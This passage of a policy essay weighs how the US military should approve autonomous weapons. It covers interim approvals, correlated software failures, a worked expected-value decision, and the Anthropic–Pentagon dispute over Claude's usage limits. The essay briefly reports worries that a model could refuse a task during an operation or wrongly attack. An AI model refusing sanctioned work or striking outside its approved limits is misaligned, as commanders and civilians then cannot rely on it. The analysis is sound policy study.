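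Officials must also use existing test results and safety measures from another service or federal agency when commanders face the same threat. The services must not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, will store technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for these reviews.

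Sharing results saves time and gives each service a larger record to judge from. But the definition of a "use" should include the surroundings, because a jammer that worked safely at a remote desert base might disrupt other radios near a city airport. Sharing can also spread mistakes, since one badly scored test could support approvals across all the services. The task force should therefore keep the raw data as well as the conclusions, so that a later reviewer can check them.

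The memo treats delay as an operational risk that commanders must weigh alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who refuses a request must send a signed explanation to the task force, and if an authority does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. These rules are reasonable in principle, because a base is exposed to drones while it waits for permission to use its defences. But the public accounts of the memo mention no requirement to explain an approval, so an official who is unsure may find it easier to say yes. A fairer rule would require a signed explanation for every decision, stating what error rate the tests can't rule out and what is likely to happen during a delay.

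*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected copy, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". It removes references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned programmes, including a line about a "fielding review" that this lawyer would have helped coordinate. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change. It may be purely administrative, since a footnote says only that language about the deputy general counsel was removed, but it would be worrying if the fielding review was dropped as well.

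Neither the press release nor these news reports mention a maximum length for interim approvals or a limit on renewals. Without these, a temporary approval can easily become permanent. Once a unit has organised its defence around a system, letting the approval lapse would leave a gap in that defence, and officials might have to record the lapse as a "risk of inaction".

An expiry date on an interim approval would help only if it were enforced. The approving official should list the missing evidence at the start, with a deadline and a named person responsible for each item. If any evidence misses its deadline, the system should lose the permissions that depend on it. A more senior official could grant one short extension in an emergency, but a second should require a full review. The Pentagon could also publish how many interim approvals had expired, been extended or become full approvals,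 without naming the systems.

The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026) may provide an outside check. It began in April and examines how far the services have followed the task force's policies on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. It may not cover interim approvals, because it started five months before the memo, but its inspectors could check whether units are still using systems after those approvals expire.

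### How staged fielding fails

Limits are hardest to keep when a unit is losing. Suppose a unit has 40 of the munitions in storage and approval to use them in one valley, but enemy tanks are arriving in the next. Its commander will be tempted to launch them there, and if nothing goes wrong, using them in the second valley may become normal practice without anyone having approved it. Israeli officers in Gaza described similar pressure on days when targets ran short.

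Engineers can build some limits into the munition, for example by making it impossible to load a search area outside the approved valley. Soldiers might die if nobody can override such a limit, so the authority should also create an emergency procedure in advance. The procedure could let a named senior commander approve ten launches in the next valley, with the results kept separate from the main record. This would stop one emergency from widening the approval for everyone, though it would not make the launches safe.

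Heavy fighting also reduces the evidence, because units need the observation drones elsewhere. They might launch 60 munitions in a week and confirm what only six of them hit. Six results without an error can't by themselves rule out an error rate of 39 percent, so a report of "no known errors" would be misleadingly reassuring. The other 54 launches should count as unknown, and the authority should not widen any limits until more results come in.

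The most dangerous failure may come with little warning. Munitions with the same software have the same weaknesses, so many can make the same mistake on the same day. Suppose units launch 100 munitions a day and the software makes a wrong attack in 1 percent of searches. If the errors are scattered, they will cause about one wrong attack a day, and observers will soon find some of them. But suppose the software fails only when low sun shines on fresh snow, which happens on one day in 100. The long-run error rate is the same, but 99 days might pass without an error before all 100 munitions launched on one day attack the wrong vehicles. After 9,900 clean launches, the formula for staged fielding would have given a 99 percent chance that the next 100 would also be clean.

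*Assured autonomy* mentions a December 2025 Waymo recall over a software issue that could cause self-driving cars to pass stopped school buses. A company can send a correction to its cars, but a munition that has lost its radio link cannot receive one. Richard and colleagues warn that groups of agents built on one or two underlying models can fail together in ways that tests of a single system can't reveal, and they recommend buying from different suppliers.

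For the munition, the authority could approve two recognisers and load each into half of the fleet. This would reduce the damage only if the recognisers had different weaknesses, but two companies may train their software on many of the same images, so testers should check whether both make mistakes on the same vehicles. A daily limit on launches is more dependable. With a limit of five, the day of low sun and fresh snow would produce at most five wrong attacks instead of 100.

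## How much restraint thin evidence justifies

A daily limit on launches has a cost. Units that launch fewer munitions leave more enemy tanks in action, and those tanks may kill soldiers. The main reason to accept this cost is epistemic humility, which means holding no more confidence in a system than the evidence supports, and acting accordingly. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how often the system will make serious errors in combat.
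2. Nobody can undo some of those errors, such as an attack on a bus full of people.
3. People tend to trust new technology more than the evidence warrants.
4. Commanders should therefore limit its use until the evidence improves.

### How well the argument holds up

Testers usually know something about a system's error rate. The invented munition's trials, for example, support an upper limit of 6.6 percent on dry ground but none over snow. Ignorance therefore justifies restraint more in some conditions than in others, and most of all for problems that testers did not foresee.

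*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) describes four types of self-driving car crash in California in 2023, only two of which developers had anticipated. Those two were missed obstacles, which accounted for 10 percent of the crashes, and planning mistakes, which accounted for 7 percent. In half of the crashes, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, possibly because the car had braked for an obstacle that did not exist. In the other 33 percent, the car responded badly when someone else did something unexpected.

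These are shares of crashes, not rates per mile, and some of the cars hit from behind may have braked for something real. But the developers evidently learned about their cars' most common problems by driving them on public roads. In one San Francisco accident, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car. The car braked but still hit her, failed to detect her underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over to the kerb. Ordinary tests with pedestrians standing in the road would not have revealed this fault.

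Whether an error can be undone depends on what the system does. If software orders too few spare parts, a clerk can usually order more, but nobody can reverse a strike on a bus. Delay can also do permanent harm, since a soldier may die because a weapon arrived late. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to take seriously the risks of fielding a system too early and too late, but by itself it does not favour waiting.

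Some evidence suggests that people trust new technology too much. Schneider's *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* describes wargames in which players on the brink of nuclear war received a cyber weapon for attacking the enemy's nuclear command system. Players tended to ignore the rules' warning that its effects were uncertain, especially if they knew little about nuclear strategy. The weapon was not AI, and the players had no good alternatives, so the result may not apply to an officer approving a munition in peacetime. It is more relevant to a commander who is losing a battle and wants to believe that a new weapon will help.

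The US Army has also made this mistake on a much larger scale. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, recalls that it reorganised itself in the 1950s around tactical nuclear weapons, which proved politically unusable. The change took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for its actual missions. In the early 2000s, the Army began redesigning its forces around automated and uncrewed systems, then cancelled the programme after spending tens of billions of dollars. Plummer chose examples that failed, so they do not show how often military confidence is misplaced.

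Armies can also trust new technology too little. Steckler notes that Ukrainian leaders at first resisted the small piloted drones their forces now depend on. Schneider warns that if soldiers come to distrust everything their AI tools produce, they may be unable to respond at all. A fielding authority can guard against both too much and too little trust by having officials write down, before each stage, the error rate they expect, then comparing it with what observers find.

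The conclusion that commanders should limit use is reasonable but vague. It could justify a ban, a first stage of 50 launches in an empty valley, or a rule against flying over snow. Anyone who calls for restraint should also say what evidence would end it, because otherwise officials can keep saying the evidence is not good enough yet.

### What restraint costs

Troops have died both because equipment arrived late and because it was fielded too soon. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American units urgently requested vehicles that could withstand mines, and Steckler writes that hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of multi-year delays. In Vietnam, by contrast, the Army rushed the M-16 rifle into service, and it often failed. The B-29 bomber entered production before testing was complete, and the United States lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire.

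The case against delay is strongest for equipment that protects people and does little harm to bystanders when it fails. A mine-resistant truck may break down, but it can't attack a civilian vehicle by mistake. Steckler accepts full autonomy for tasks such as intercepting a missile aimed at a city. The case is much weaker for software that adds buildings to a target list, because buildings don't move and there is usually time for a person to check them.

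Rival armies may not wait for better evidence. Steckler argues that an army that starts adopting AI only after a major war begins may be too late, because factories, training and doctrine take years to change. This is a strong reason to prepare early, but most of the preparation does not require autonomous attacks. Units could buy the munition, train with it and use it under an operator's guidance with its autonomous mode off.

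A rival's progress also doesn't show that a particular weapon works. The Pentagon fielded Switchblade drones relatively quickly, but limited early testing had left them unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine, and they underperformed. Steckler wants the Pentagon to remove many of the obstacles to adopting AI, such as cumbersome contracting and a shortage of technical staff. He would keep testing and human oversight but modernise them, partly because soldiers won't use systems they don't trust.

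Some writers doubt that an army would lose much by moving more slowly. Plummer, writing before the campaign against Iran, describes AI's military benefits so far as evolutionary, and would use it now where it has proven itself, in intelligence analysis, logistics, training and administration. Steckler, writing after the campaign, concluded that faster strikes there had not led to strategic success. Both mainly argue against claims that AI will transform whole armies. Even if it never does, the munition could still save a company of soldiers in a valley where signals are jammed.

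Another objection is that only real use creates a record. Cummings partly supports this, arguing that simulation alone may never reveal some hidden faults. But armies seldom share their failures, whereas American regulators require companies to report self-driving car crashes, which lets outsiders analyse them. Using a weapon without recording the results exposes people to its errors and teaches the army very little. Cummings recommends building physical test ranges for military AI, which could reveal some faults before combat.

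Ukraine has gone furthest in learning about systems by using them. It has cut the time for testing and approving uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes bad, "we simply stop using it". This approach works well for cheap piloted drones but poorly for a munition whose worst error may happen where no one sees it.

People also make mistakes, some of which software could prevent. According to NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter from a US national commission, mistaken identification is the leading cause of unintended attacks in combat, and better target recognition could reduce civilian casualties. Schneider says AI may also reduce the danger from fear, anger and fatigue. These are good reasons to want the technology, but they support a particular system only if someone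 has compared it with people on the same task. In the Army's evaluations of Maven up to 2024, human analysts identified more objects correctly than the software.

Such a comparison also has to include everyone who helps the machine. Cummings points out that self-driving car companies rely on remote human operators, so their safety record reflects both the software and the people supervising it. The munition has no remote operator once it loses its radio link.

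Finally, the older weapon may do more harm. Suppose a commander will attack a column of tanks beside a village with or without the new munition. Twenty munitions might destroy the column and hit one wrong vehicle, while several hundred unguided shells might destroy it along with ten houses. Refusing the munition would then harm the village more. But this holds only if the unit would otherwise use the shells. If the tanks are out of artillery range, the alternative may be no attack at all. Commanders with cheap munitions may also order attacks they would never have made with shells.

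### A worked decision

A fielding authority can compare these harms with simple arithmetic. Suppose units expect to need 1,000 autonomous searches over the next year, 500 in each half. The munition is either good, with one wrong attack in 1,000 searches, or bad, with one in 20. Officials think there is an 80 percent chance it is good. On average, each search spares their own side harm worth 1 point, while each wrong attack subtracts 75 points.

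The authority has three options:

- **Field now:** units make all 1,000 searches, and nobody checks the results during the year.
- **Limited use first:** units make 100 searches in the first half, with observers watching every one, and 500 in the second half if the munition proves good.
- **Wait:** testers run more trials in the first half, and units make 500 searches in the second half if the munition passes.

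A search with a good munition is worth 1 − 75/1,000 = 0.925 points on average. With a bad one, it is worth 1 − 75/20 = −2.75 points. To keep the example simple, assume that a good munition always passes and that watching 100 real searches always exposes a bad one. The expected scores are then:

field now = 800 × 0.925 − 200 × 2.75 = 190

limited use first = 80 × 0.925 − 20 × 2.75 + 400 × 0.925 = 389

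wait = 400 × 0.925 = 370, if the trials also expose every bad munition

The trials might expose a bad munition only half the time, because they cannot reproduce every enemy disguise. The table includes this possibility, along with two alternative penalties for a wrong attack. Never using the autonomous mode would score zero.

| Cost of a wrong attack | Field now | Limited use first | Wait, trials expose every bad munition | Wait, trials expose half |
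|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 730 | 463 | 390 | 378 |
| 75 points | 190 | 389 | 370 | 233 |
| 200 points | −1,160 | 204 | 320 | −130 |

If a wrong attack counts as a loss of 25 points, as it might where nearly every vehicle is military, fielding now is best. At 75 points, limited use is best. At 200 points, which might be the right figure for a town, waiting is best if the trials expose every bad munition. If they expose only half of them, limited use is better, because the 100 watched searches do less harm than a bad munition that passes the trials and goes into wide use.

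The harm caused by delay matters just as much. If a unit is close to being overrun, each search might spare it 3 points of harm instead of 1. If a wrong attack still counts as 75 points of harm, fielding now would score 2,190 and limited use 1,389. The choice depends on the ratio between the two harms, so officials do not need to agree on what a point represents. But they have to decide how many soldiers' lives would justify the risk of hitting a bus, and some people would refuse to make that comparison.

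The benefit of limited use comes from what observers learn. If nobody watched the first 100 searches and units made the other 500 anyway, the score at 75 points would fall from 389 to 114. Even a good munition has about a 10 percent chance of making at least one wrong attack in 100 searches, so the authority could allow one wrong attack and stop use after the second. That rule would keep more than 99 percent of good munitions and catch about 96 percent of bad ones.

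Overconfidence can reverse the decision. If officials put the chance that the munition is good at 90 percent instead of 80, fielding now would score 558 and limited use 472. That small change would be enough to send a possibly bad munition to every unit, so officials should be able to explain how they arrived at their figure.

The sum also doesn't show who bears each harm. Soldiers get most of the benefit, and their commanders can press their case with the fielding authority, while no one there represents the people on the bus. A high score would not by itself make the munition lawful to use in a town.

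### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known dispute over restraint concerns a language model, not a small recogniser like the munition's. It began in autumn 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be.

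Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but gave it three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. When it refused, the government designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

Anthropic risked a lot of business by refusing, so its warning deserves weight, although a reputation for caution may also help it sell to other customers. The restriction was a weak safeguard because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

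The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement" either, according to the radio station WFMD. So the argument was largely about who should set the limits. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty if an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a serious concern, since a commander cannot renegotiate a contract during a battle. But Anthropic's two restrictions were known in advance, so commanders could have planned around them or chosen another supplier.

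The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and cause deaths, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic worried that the model might attack when it should not. Both worries rest on the model's unpredictability. At a hearing in May, one judge called the model "still unpredictable" and another called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A fielding authority would need to measure both kinds of error, because fixing one can make the other worse.

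On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and that its designation of the company under one statute was invalid. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person" and, in the majority's view, does not require hostile intent. The California injunction therefore still stands, but the Pentagon can use the second statute to exclude Anthropic from its contracts.

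Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant a rehearing. The rulings so far concern the government's treatment of a supplier and do not settle whether Claude could safely choose targets, so neither side can cite them as test evidence.

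Cummings goes further than Anthropic and considers generative AI, the technology behind Claude, highly unsuitable for weapons. Some of her evidence comes from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and we can infer little about current models from its poor results at spatial reasoning. Her broader concern about unpredictable output still applies, but testers would need to measure that unpredictability in the model an army plans to use.

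### Objections that evidence cannot answer

Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons is mostly about evidence. Amodei described some uses as outside what "today's technology can safely and reliably do", which implies that better technology could remove the objection. A supplier that takes this position should say what error rate it would accept, and in what conditions. Anthropic also has objections that better test results would not remove. It said that dropping its restrictions would contradict its values, and its case against mass surveillance rests partly on the harm that even accurate surveillance could do to democracy.

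A report by CNA (2017), an American research organisation, noted that about a dozen states and some prominent scientists wanted a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. They feared civilian casualties, doubted that machines could comply with the law of war and had other ethical concerns. Good test results could ease the fear of casualties and some of the legal doubts, but they would not persuade someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill a person.

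António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called lethal autonomous weapons morally repugnant. In *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023), he urged states to agree by 2026 on a binding ban on those that work without human control and cannot comply with the law of war. His moral objection would remain even if a weapon never struck the wrong target, but whether a weapon can comply with the law depends partly on its capabilities. After November's conference in Geneva, states will almost certainly miss his deadline.

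Cummings opposes outright bans because the AI in a weapon may also be in a household device or an airliner. This is a good argument against banning the technology but a weak one against banning a particular use. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits the weapons while letting industry use many of the same chemicals. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce, because a software update could make a piloted drone autonomous without changing how it looks.

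Someone who objects to the invented munition's 6.6 percent limit on dry ground might accept it after 5,000 more clean searches. But the tanks it attacks have crews, and someone who objects to software choosing which crew will die would still object if the munition never mistook a bus for a tank. The fielding authority cannot resolve that objection with more trials, because it is a matter for legislators and treaty negotiators.
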